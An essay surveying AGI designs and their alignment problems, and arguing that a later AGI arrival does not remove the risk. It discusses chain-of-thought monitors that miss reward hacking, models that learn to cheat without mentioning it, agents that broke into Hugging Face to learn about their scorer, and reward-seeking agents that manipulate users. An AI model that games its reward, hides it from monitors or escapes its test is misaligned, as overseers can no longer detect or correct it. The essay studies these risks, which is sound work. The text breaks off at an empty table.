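An LLM's behaviour starts from imitation. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes contrasts this with how people learn from each other. When an LLM trains on a sentence, it becomes more likely to write the same words in the same context, whether or not it has any reason to. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, perhaps because they admire the skateboarder. An LLM can therefore acquire kind behaviour directly from kind people's writing. Byrnes accepts that the apparent niceness of today's LLMs is some evidence that they aren't secretly callous.

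Some researchers argue that a system trained only to imitate people would almost certainly not take over the world and let humanity die out. No human has ever controlled all of humanity, and very few would accept its extinction, so a system that did either would be imitating people badly. But nobody has ever had the ability to take over the world, so we can't learn much from history about how many people would do it if they could. Defenders reply that most people lose interest in taking big risks for more wealth once they have plenty. That may be true of most people, but a few exceptions could be enough for a takeover. The argument is strongest for systems that are no more powerful than the people they imitate.

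It also applies less as developers add more reinforcement learning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned some of their cheating from reward, and Byrnes already saw a small but growing amount of callous behaviour in the reasoning models of early 2025.

Reinforcement learning can also make an LLM's reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. Many LLMs write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another AI can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Research in 2025 found that such monitoring often exposed cheating, but that models also left out things that had influenced their answers. When researchers at OpenAI penalised a model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

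Later work found that the reasoning can mislead a monitor even if nobody penalises it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions:

- One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it.
- Another asked for fair scores for two equally good responses but rewarded a preference for the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
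- A coding task asked for a correct program but rewarded programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

By the end of training, the models did what the faulty reward favoured in an average of 87% of cases. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases. On the first task, a model could write about keeping to the word limit and then produce an answer three times too long.

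If the monitor had an independent 18% chance of catching a model on each attempt, its chance of catching the model at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.82^10, or 86%. But the misses probably aren't independent, because a model that has learned to cheat without mentioning it will tend to do so every time. On the Gemini task, the monitor's overall score was never above 0.04 out of 1.

These are simple habits, though, and a model can write too much without thinking about it. An elaborate plot would take more thought. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to evade a monitor when a task was hard enough that they had to reason in writing. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could also learn a lot from what the agents wrote. Monitoring is therefore probably better at catching complicated schemes than bad habits, but this advantage will shrink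 if models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

Developers can also repair some of the damage. Yan and Hewitt had another LLM guess from a model's outputs and scores what the reward favoured, then added that guess to the model's instructions during training. This improved their two measures of monitoring by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training largely restored readability after pressure to shorten reasoning or satisfy a monitor had reduced it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that reinforcement learning sometimes makes reasoning more informative, depending on the training data, but that better performance doesn't imply greater transparency. Developers seem to have considerable control over how readable their models are, but a company in a hurry might not use it.

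### Planners with fixed objectives

Yann LeCun wants to replace LLM agents with planners built on world models. His slides in LeCun (2026), *World Models*, describe a system that chooses its actions roughly as follows:

1. It estimates the current state of the world from its sensors and memory.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. Its world model predicts the state that each action would lead to.
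4. A task objective scores how far the final state is from what the user asked for.
5. Guardrail objectives add a cost for any predicted state that breaks a safety rule.
6. It searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost.

The total for a plan of n steps is:

cost = T(s_n) + Σ G(s_t)

Here s_t is the predicted state after step t, T is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost, added up over every step. For long tasks, a higher level of the system sets goals for a lower one. For a trip from New York University to Paris, for example, the higher level might set the goal of reaching the airport, and the lower level would plan how to get to the street and find a taxi.

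According to The Decoder, LeCun's examples of guardrails include obedience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm around while holding a kitchen knife near people. He compares them to animal instincts. An LLM avoids harm through habits learned in training, which an unusual request may bypass, while LeCun's planner would apply its guardrails to every plan. LeCun (2024) wanted AI to be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares making AI safe to making aircraft safe.

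The guardrails work only if their costs are high enough. Suppose a kitchen robot has a slow plan with a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost. A quicker plan, which swings a knife past someone, has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 3. The robot picks the quick plan because its total cost is 4, which is less than 5. Doubling the guardrail's weight raises that total to 7, so the robot picks the slow plan instead. Engineers could also forbid such plans outright, but the robot would still have to recognise every situation where the rule applied.

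Byrnes thinks the proposal is incomplete here. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he examines LeCun's original 2022 design, which gave the agent a fixed "intrinsic cost", a built-in measure of discomfort. It might include hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human company and distress at human pain. Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity could lead an agent to seek power. For example, a robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it.

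He also thinks nobody knows how to write the social objectives in code. One attempt would be to have people rate how happy the humans in videos look, train a network to predict the ratings, and build it into the agent. Such an agent might give its highest score to a room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, who keep thanking it for the drugs, because the ratings wouldn't have covered anything like that. A good planner would also tend to find such mistakes, since it searches a huge range of plans for the one that scores best.

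LeCun's 2022 design makes the intrinsic cost impossible to change so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, but this would also preserve any error the designers made in it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply, suggests changes to the architecture that might answer Byrnes's criticism.

LeCun's design has an advantage over an LLM because engineers know where its objectives are and can check a plan before the system acts on it. But the world model makes its predictions in a learned abstract code, so people may find those predictions harder to read than an LLM's chain of thought. Engineers learned to make aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but that method would work poorly for a machine that could prevent people from repairing it.

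### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future AI agents to rely less on human examples and learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They think imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

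Silver and Sutton describe agents that would learn continuously for years, pursue distant goals and get their rewards from measurements of the world instead of from human judges. The agents might also give up human language for more efficient ways of thinking. Of the five designs, this one is the most worrying on all four properties. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene and that the agents might be harder to interpret.

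They suggest keeping such agents under control by letting users adjust the reward. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be:

reward = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken)

The user would report how satisfied they were, and the system would change the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in response. Silver and Sutton argue that this would often let people correct a bad reward before it did much damage. For example, an agent told to make paperclips could receive a different reward once people became concerned, well before it had used up the Earth's resources. They also expect slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI could improve itself. However, this wouldn't slow an agent learning to hack computers.

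Byrnes replies that an agent could earn more reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by drugging the user to make them sleep longer. Changing the weights wouldn't help if every possible set of weights rewarded some kind of cheating. If the reward depended on the user's satisfaction, the agent could manipulate or force the user into reporting higher satisfaction.

A perfect reward function might not be enough either, because an agent can learn to value something other than its reward. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug. Their brains would reward them for taking it, but they don't want to become addicts, and some addicts take medicine that blocks the reward. The example shows that designers can't infer an agent's goals from its reward function.

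A reader replied to Byrnes that companies might have to solve cheating anyway to make their agents highly capable. Byrnes agrees that developers can correct the cheating they see today. But he expects correction to fail once an agent can foresee it and hide what it is doing, as he also argues about brain-like AGI.

Byrnes is "all-but-certain" that a powerful agent of this kind would only pretend to be kind, unless someone invents a better reward function. This seems too confident about the agents that developers are likely to build. Silver and Sutton think today's technology is a good enough foundation, so their agents might well start as LLMs and keep some of the habits they learned from people. It is unknown how much of this would survive years of learning from reward, and Byrnes's argument becomes stronger as less of the training comes from people.

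### Separating prediction from action

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid giving AI goals of its own. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data and estimate how likely each one is. Another would use the theories to answer questions:

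P(answer) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

The system could also check what other AI systems propose to do. In a made-up example, it gives one theory a 90% chance of being true and another 10%. An agent proposes an action that has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second. The overall chance of serious harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. If the limit were 1%, the system would block the action, while a system that considered only the more likely theory would allow it.

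Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. He had been one of the most alarmed people in the field, but he told Fortune that his new research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026).

The main objection is that users would turn the predictor into an agent. Someone could ask it which action was most likely to make money, carry out that action, report the result and ask again, and a short program could automate this. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete AI that only gives advice, because agents act faster and can choose what to learn from. LLMs began as text predictors, and companies soon turned them into agents.

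Using Scientist AI to check agents partly addresses the risk from agents that people will build anyway. But it protects the world only if everyone with a powerful agent uses such a check and sets a cautious limit. The checker would also have to foresee harm about as well as the agent could, including harm the agent was trying to disguise. If researchers can build a predictor with no goals, they will have one safer system, but they will still have to persuade other people not to build dangerous ones.

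### Many limited systems

Eric Drexler questioned whether AGI would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of them would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do everything an AGI could. Each service would have limited resources and would not need goals about what happened after it finished its job.

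Services could also check each other's work. If three checkers each missed 10% of dangerous plans independently, all three would miss only 0.1%. But if they were copies of the same model, they might miss the same plans, and together they could still miss close to 10%. Critics have doubted that services would remain separate, because a single agent that understands a whole project may do it better than a chain of specialists. A company that wanted such an agent could build one out of services.

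In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI might first appear as a network of agents, none of them generally intelligent, that divide up work according to their skills. They treat such a network as a danger in itself, which companies could miss if they test one model at a time. They recommend confining the agents to controlled markets that record what they do, give them reputations they can lose, and limit their contact with the outside world.

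The Hugging Face attack makes this concern more credible, since the agents acted as a group. They don't fit Drexler's description very well, because they were capable general-purpose agents, not narrow specialists. But the test's designers had also intended each agent to work alone on a limited task, and such limits help only if someone enforces them.

Here is roughly how the five designs compare:

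| Design | Long-term goals | Readable reasoning | Learning after release | Main source of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agents | Increasingly, as tasks get longer | Partly | Mostly notes and memory so far | People first, then reward |
| World-model planners | Depends on the objectives | Objectives yes, predictions less so | Intended | Objectives written by designers |
| Agents that learn from experience | Yes | Probably poor | Constant | Reward |
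| Scientist AI | None intended | Intended | Possible, from new data | Explaining data |
| Networks of limited systems | Not individually, but perhaps as a group | Messages can be recorded | New services can appear | Varies |

### Dangers that need no AGI

Some serious dangers don't depend on any of these designs becoming AGI. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a malicious expert developing a new biological weapon doesn't need a general AI, only one that is very good at biology. The expert would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whether or not the AI is general. AI could also help people carry out large cyber attacks or manipulate others without matching human ability at most other tasks.

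Because AI's abilities are so uneven, Transformer expects the first society-wide harm to come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Transformer accepts that the risk of losing control of AI altogether depends on AGI. A smaller loss of control can happen sooner, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI must copy the brain, and is therefore a long way off, has reason to worry less about a permanent loss of control in the near future, but no reason to worry less about misuse in biology or hacking.

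## If AGI comes decades later than expected, does the concern remain?

People who think AGI needs a theory of the brain, or some other missing ingredient, usually expect it late. Many of them conclude that the danger of losing control of it can wait too. The argument against waiting has four steps:

1. If civilisation survives and research continues, someone will probably build AGI eventually.
2. When it arrives, the conditional risk will be substantial unless people have prepared for it.
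3. A later date does nothing by itself to remove that risk.
4. Preparation may take decades.

None of these steps depends on a particular date, so a forecaster who moves AGI from 2035 to 2065 hasn't refuted any of them. A later date mainly affects what follows from the fourth step, because people may be able to start preparing later and still have enough time.

### The argument from eventual arrival

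Scott Alexander made a version of this argument on Slate Star Codex in 2015. He made five claims: that people will eventually create human-level AI, that AI will then advance far beyond that level, that humanity's existence will eventually depend on whether such an AI shares its goals, that useful research is possible now, and that researchers should therefore start. He put more than 95% on each of the first three and around 50% on each of the last two. If each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.95³ × 0.5², or 21%, though Alexander didn't do this calculation himself. His readers mostly accepted the first three claims but disputed whether there was any point in working on the problem so early.

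In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to make the case from weaker premises. He thinks superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is only a matter of time, and that reasonable people should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. He also thinks nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that AI risk deserves urgent research and precautions, because people shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. Someone whose best guess for superintelligence is 2080 could accept all of this, because they could still give it a small chance of arriving by 2030.

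One reader objected that almost every decade passes without superintelligence, so the chance for any particular decade starts out well below 1%, and that progress in LLMs doesn't raise it because they lack abilities that AGI would need. The reader also cited Ada Lovelace, who warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, a century before the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that decades aren't all alike, and that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that follows surprising progress and in which many experts take the prospect seriously. He added that Lovelace could reasonably have been 99% sure that computing would soon hit an obstacle, which would still have left a 1% chance that it wouldn't.

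Another reader started with a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, then divided by five to allow for doubts about the next decade in particular, leaving 0.5%. People can argue about these numbers, but anyone who dismisses the risk because AGI is far off needs a much lower estimate. Chappell's conclusion gives a reason to take the problem seriously but doesn't determine how much anyone should spend on it.

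It also isn't certain that AGI will be built. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, say that treating AGI as inevitable is technological determinism, since governments could decide to avoid it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, also thinks a ban on superintelligence is possible, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. But the argument requires only that AGI is likely. A ban that every capable country obeyed for decades would also take a long time to negotiate and enforce, so hoping for one is a poor reason to delay preparing.

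*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects some older estimates. Experts in one survey gave human-level AI an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In another, the median expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at about 10%. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and the questions differed, but none of the figures is negligible.

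### Sceptics over a thousand years

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, is relevant to the third step. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

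The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics' median for very bad outcomes from AI was about 30%, compared with about 40% for the concerned group. These outcomes included a steep fall in human well-being, so the 30% isn't directly comparable with the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. Still, a constant yearly risk that added up to 30% over a thousand years would add up to about 2.7% by 2100, far more than the sceptics estimated. Unless the broader definition explains nearly all of the difference, they expected most of the danger to come after 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) likewise notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

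Twenty-two people are a small sample, and nobody has a track record of thousand-year forecasts. The result still suggests that much of the disagreement was about when dangerous AI will arrive, and that these sceptics didn't think a delay would make it safe. A catastrophe in 2400 would kill nobody alive today, so someone who thinks only existing people matter morally could accept the sceptics' figures and do nothing.

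### Mars, asteroids and aliens

The best-known argument for waiting comes from the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies both that the problem is remote and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet.

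Stuart Russell answers the first in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He asks whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. When to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. He also thinks Ng's comparison leaves out what AI developers are trying to do. In Russell's version, humanity is planning to move to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat there.

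Asteroids also show why an early effort can be easier. To miss the Earth, an asteroid heading for its centre has to shift sideways by at least the planet's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. Ignoring the complications of orbits, a push ten years before impact has to change the asteroid's speed by about 2 centimetres a second, and a push one year before by about 20. A spacecraft that could deflect the asteroid with ten years left might therefore fail with only one.

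Steven Byrnes retells another of Russell's comparisons in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, revised in July 2024. Aliens announce that they will arrive in 50 years and transform the world beyond recognition, and telescopes show their ships getting closer. Byrnes imagines people replying that 50 years is a long time, that a hundred people preparing is plenty, and that heart disease is the real threat.

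Both comparisons make the danger more definite than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know what an impact would do, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive, how it will work or whether it will be hostile. Unlike an asteroid, AGI is also something people are building and could stop building. Byrnes doubts that they would, because thousands of researchers in many countries disagree about almost everything and some work in secret military laboratories. The comparisons refute the idea that a distant problem can always wait, but they don't answer the other half of Ng's claim, because they don't show that useful work on AGI is possible now.

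### What a ten-year wait costs

Delaying safety research raises the chance that AGI arrives before the research is finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AGI safe takes 20 years of work, and that AGI has a 35% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 30. The chance that AGI arrives before researchers finish is then 35% if they start now and 50% if they start in ten years, an increase of 15 percentage points.

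People who favour waiting might say that the work will go faster once researchers know more about AGI. The table includes that possibility, and assumes that the chance of arrival rises evenly between years 20 and 30:

| Start | Years of work needed | Finish | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | Year 20 | 35% |
| In ten years | 20 | Year 30 | 50% |
| In ten years | 12 | Year 22 | 38% |
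| In ten years | 10 | Year 20 | 35% |

A ten-year wait therefore has to shorten the job by ten years to avoid delaying its completion. If it shortens the job by eight, the risk of being late rises by only three points, which might be worth accepting if waiting also saved a lot of money.

If everyone knew that AGI couldn't arrive for 50 years, a 20-year safety research project could safely start in 30. Nobody knows that, so it makes sense to start now. Someone who thinks AGI will probably come late might put only a 5% chance on it arriving within 20 years and 15% within 30. Even for them, waiting ten years to start would triple the chance that AGI arrives before the research is finished. This calculation is crude because it treats unfinished research as useless, when it could prevent some accidents.

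In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord applies similar reasoning to his own plans. He used to think it was too late to write another book about existential risk, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he sees only about a 1 in 5 chance of world-transforming AI arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks people who work on AI risk probably do too little that takes five years or more to have much effect, such as starting a research field or training students.

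### Why finishing early is useful

Byrnes thinks it would be better to know how to make AGI safe ten years before it arrives than just in time, and better still to know twenty years before. He compares this with nuclear power. Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a chain reaction with control rods before he started the first one. Byrnes gives three reasons for starting AGI safety work early:

- **Early research can change which AGI people build.** Researchers are already choosing between brain-like designs, LLMs, brain emulation and other approaches, mostly according to what will get them a job or a publication. If one design turned out to be much more dangerous, it would be easier to move to another before companies had built an industry around it. This is the closest parallel to pushing an asteroid early.
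- **Nobody knows how long the research will take.** It might even show that safety is impossible for some designs, which people would need to know well in advance.
- **Agreement takes time.** Someone could publish a correct proof that a design was unsafe and still fail to persuade the people who had built their careers on it. Byrnes mentions evolution and plate tectonics. Alfred Wegener proposed that continents move in 1912, and most geologists didn't accept it until the 1960s.

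The third reason is probably the strongest if AGI is far off. The first depends on whether safety researchers can predict which designs are dangerous, and the designs may change completely in 30 years. But if experts take decades to agree, even a solution found tomorrow might not be in general use by 2045. Byrnes also cites Chernobyl as a warning, since people already knew how to control a reactor but didn't follow best practice.

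Byrnes doubts that LLMs will become AGI, but he is annoyed by people who think the only possible reason for alarm is that LLMs might kill everyone within a few years. He says they talk as if a different kind of AGI killing everyone in 2045 would be "perfectly fine and normal".

### Better informed later

Robin Hanson, who expected human-level AI to take far longer than most AI forecasters do, has argued that people will know more about the problem when it is closer. In his 2017 blog post *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he argued that a large early effort makes sense mainly if one system could suddenly improve itself and take over, which he thought unlikely. In his view, if progress is gradual, researchers will see problems in weaker systems and can fix them using knowledge of how the systems work. Meanwhile, people could invest the money and do more with it later.

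Alexander anticipated this in 2015 and gave three reasons not to leave the work to later generations. Tests on weak systems could mislead researchers, because an AI that cures cancer by inventing drugs while people can switch it off might choose a worse method once they can't. AI might also go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to study the first human-level system. Even without these problems, he argued, the 25 years he thought were left weren't long for hard questions, since philosophers had failed to resolve Pascal's wager in about 345 years.

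Alexander also considered the objection that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have recommended keeping punch cards in a locked box where German spies couldn't read them. Alexander replied that some problems affect very broad classes of mind, whatever the details of their design. He argued, for example, that any system that learns from rewards may find a way to interfere with the reward itself, and that a system that calculates expected value might obey anyone who made a big enough threat, however implausible.

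Eleven years later, Alexander's first example looks like a success. Today's LLM agents learn partly from rewards, some of them cheat, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so mainly to find out about their scorer. Some researchers in 2015 identified this problem even though they had no LLMs like today's to study. The second example has mattered much less so far. Early work can therefore be useful, but researchers can't easily tell in advance which parts will be.

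Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), describes this difficulty as nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach may discover that it was the wrong risk, the wrong approach, or something that other people would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was then worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. But he listed four kinds of work that are better done early:

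- **Changing course.** The longer people go in the wrong direction, the more effort they waste.
- **Improving skills or organisations.** People can use a lasting improvement for longer if they make it sooner.
- **Growth.** An hour spent persuading people to join a cause might eventually lead to a hundred hours of their work. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades.
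- **Work in sequence.** Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research may be like that. Ord was least sure about this one.

Ord's list addresses much of Hanson's objection without rejecting it. Someone convinced that AGI is 40 years away should spend less on fixing today's models to prepare for AGI, and more on training researchers and finding out which problems are likely to last. In 2026 Ord added a reason to do some direct work on AI safety early too. Fewer people work on it now than probably will later, so each of them may achieve more. He thinks that in choosing between quick and slow projects, this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow one will finish too late.

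A reader of Miles Brundage's *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) explained how their own safety research would depend on when AGI was due. They would scale up the best existing methods, despite their faults, if it were five years away, look for new ideas if it were ten, and spend more time mentoring people and clarifying the problems if it were twenty. Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought most of what governments and companies should do was the same in all of these cases, including better risk assessment, serious regulation and basic safety research. He agreed that plans for one year and for a hundred would be very different.

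### Slow adoption and time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more reassuring picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from changing how people and organisations work, which takes years. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs as well as replace the steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful. On this view, the world will have time to adapt even if a laboratory builds very capable AI soon.

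This argument is persuasive about hospitals, factories and government offices, but less reassuring about an AI that acts without anyone adopting it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have used them for that purpose, and Hugging Face hadn't chosen to adopt them.

Slow adoption could still help by keeping an AGI dependent on people for longer, since companies would take longer to automate work such as running power stations and making chips. Byrnes concedes that an AGI that needed people for this work would be killing itself if it killed everyone. He expects this dependence to last for years rather than decades, and thinks an AGI might secure its position irreversibly in the meantime. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly industries change, his estimate may be too short.

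They also recommend making society more resilient, which means limiting the damage from accidents and misuse whatever form AI takes. People who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060 could both support most of that. People disagree about whether it would be enough, because resilience works best against damage that people can survive and learn from.

### Present harms

Loi and colleagues object that attention to distant catastrophes draws resources away from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination, poor working conditions for people who help train AI, and the local effects of data centres. They give three reasons why the distant risks get too much weight:

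1. Predictions of AGI treat a speculative technology as inevitable.
2. Estimates of its risk look scientific but come from polls of opinion about something unprecedented. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations makes every present concern look trivial.
3. The result looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it pushes aside rights and justice, which are harder to count.

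They also think the focus suits AI companies, since it lets the companies appear responsible without changing their business. They still say that they take long-term risks seriously and that future people matter.

The second reason is a good objection to anyone who relies on astronomical numbers, but the concern about AGI doesn't need them. If, to use invented figures, there were a 1% chance of AGI within ten years and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive would be 8 million. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 12 million in ten years. On these figures AI risk would deserve roughly as much attention as road safety, which nobody thinks makes human rights trivial. The probabilities are guesses, as Loi and colleagues stress, but a government that ignores the risk is also relying on a guess that it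 is close to zero.

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether concern about distant risks crowds out concern about present ones, using experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments didn't test how legislators spend their time or foundations spend their money, where a fixed budget could force a choice between the two. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety research. That figure also weakens the argument Alexander made in 2015, when he could say that Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one boxing match as anyone had ever spent on AI risk.

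Loi and colleagues suggest that violations of rights could weaken democracy, and that weak democracies might fail to cooperate against existential threats. This link becomes more important if AGI is decades away, because today's institutions will have that long to improve or decay before anyone needs them to control it.

### What changes during a delay

People could use a delay to do research, pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties. A delay also changes the world that AGI arrives in. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies and the main AI methods may be different, China may have overtaken the West in making chips, and high unemployment may have changed public opinion about AI. People who warned about AGI may also have lost influence because so many years went by without it.

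Computing power will probably be cheaper if AGI comes decades late. If its price halves every two and a half years, it halves eight times in 20 years, and a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million. Many more companies and some criminal groups could afford that. If AGI is late only because nobody has found the right algorithm, whoever finds it may need very little money to use it.

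More developers means more chances for one of them to make a disastrous mistake. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. With a hundred, it is 63%. To bring the total back to 5%, safety research would have to cut each developer's chance to about 0.05%. These numbers are only illustrative, since the first successful AGI might change the odds by helping to stop the others. But a delay could add enough developers to cancel out the benefit of more time for safety research.

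A long delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a well-behaved AGI might help to prevent. Whether a later arrival is safer overall depends on how much of the extra time people use to prepare for AGI, and on how large these other risks are.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom now emphasises a different concern, that people will die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing and disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

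In his simplest model, Bostrom compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. People now alive have about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence went well and kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they might have about 1,400. With a probability p of catastrophe, launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. His more complicated models allow for safety progress, for people caring less about the distant future, and for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. He still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

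About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If they would otherwise have lived to benefit from superintelligence, then by the same way of counting, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. A year of intense safety work on a nearly finished system might do that, but a year's delay because nobody knows how to build AGI, with few people preparing for it, probably wouldn't. This fits Bostrom's recommendation, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

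In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's models do leave out a lot. They count only people who are alive now, though ordinary people also want their children to live and the world to continue. In the preface to the version he posted online, Bostrom says that he set aside the question of which date would minimise existential risk, and that anyone choosing a date all things considered would need to include it.

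Counting future generations changes the answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants to maximise total well-being over the whole future, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who accepts that reasoning should welcome a late AGI if the delay gives people time to make it safer, while someone who cares only about people now alive might regret the delay. Both would still want researchers to use the extra decades to prepare.

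## How much does the assumption move a risk estimate?

The design of AGI and its date both affect the risk, and a formula shows how they combine:

risk by date T = Σ_d ∫_now^T f_d(t) · r_d(t) dt

The variable d stands for a design, such as an LLM agent or a brain-like AGI. The function f_d(t) is the probability density that the first AGI has design d and arrives at time t, and r_d(t) is the conditional risk of existential catastrophe from such an AGI. The integral adds up the product of the two from now until T, and the sum adds the results for all the designs.

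Suppose someone thinks there is a 3% chance that the first AGI arrives in 2040 as an LLM agent, with a conditional risk of 20%, and a 1% chance that it arrives that year as a brain-like AGI, with a conditional risk of 10%. The year 2040 then adds 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 percentage points to their total risk estimate. Adding up the contributions from every year up to T gives the risk by T.

Only one design can come first, so the chances for all designs add up to 100%, or less if AGI might never arrive. The conditional risk has to include whatever the first AGI leads to, including any more dangerous AI it helps build. For example, brain emulations might help build such an AI. The formula leaves out harm from AI that falls short of AGI.

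Someone who thinks AGI must be human-like sets f to zero for every other design. Someone who thinks only that the first AGI will probably be human-like raises f for human-like designs and lowers it for the others. Believing that human-like AGI would be safer lowers r for human-like designs and does not change f.

### Two forecasters

Forecaster A thinks only a brain-like AGI is possible, while forecaster B thinks many designs would work. They agree that a brain-like AGI would carry a conditional risk of 10%, and B puts the risk at 15% for other designs. All the numbers are invented:

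| | A, by 2060 | B, by 2060 | A, by 2150 | B, by 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
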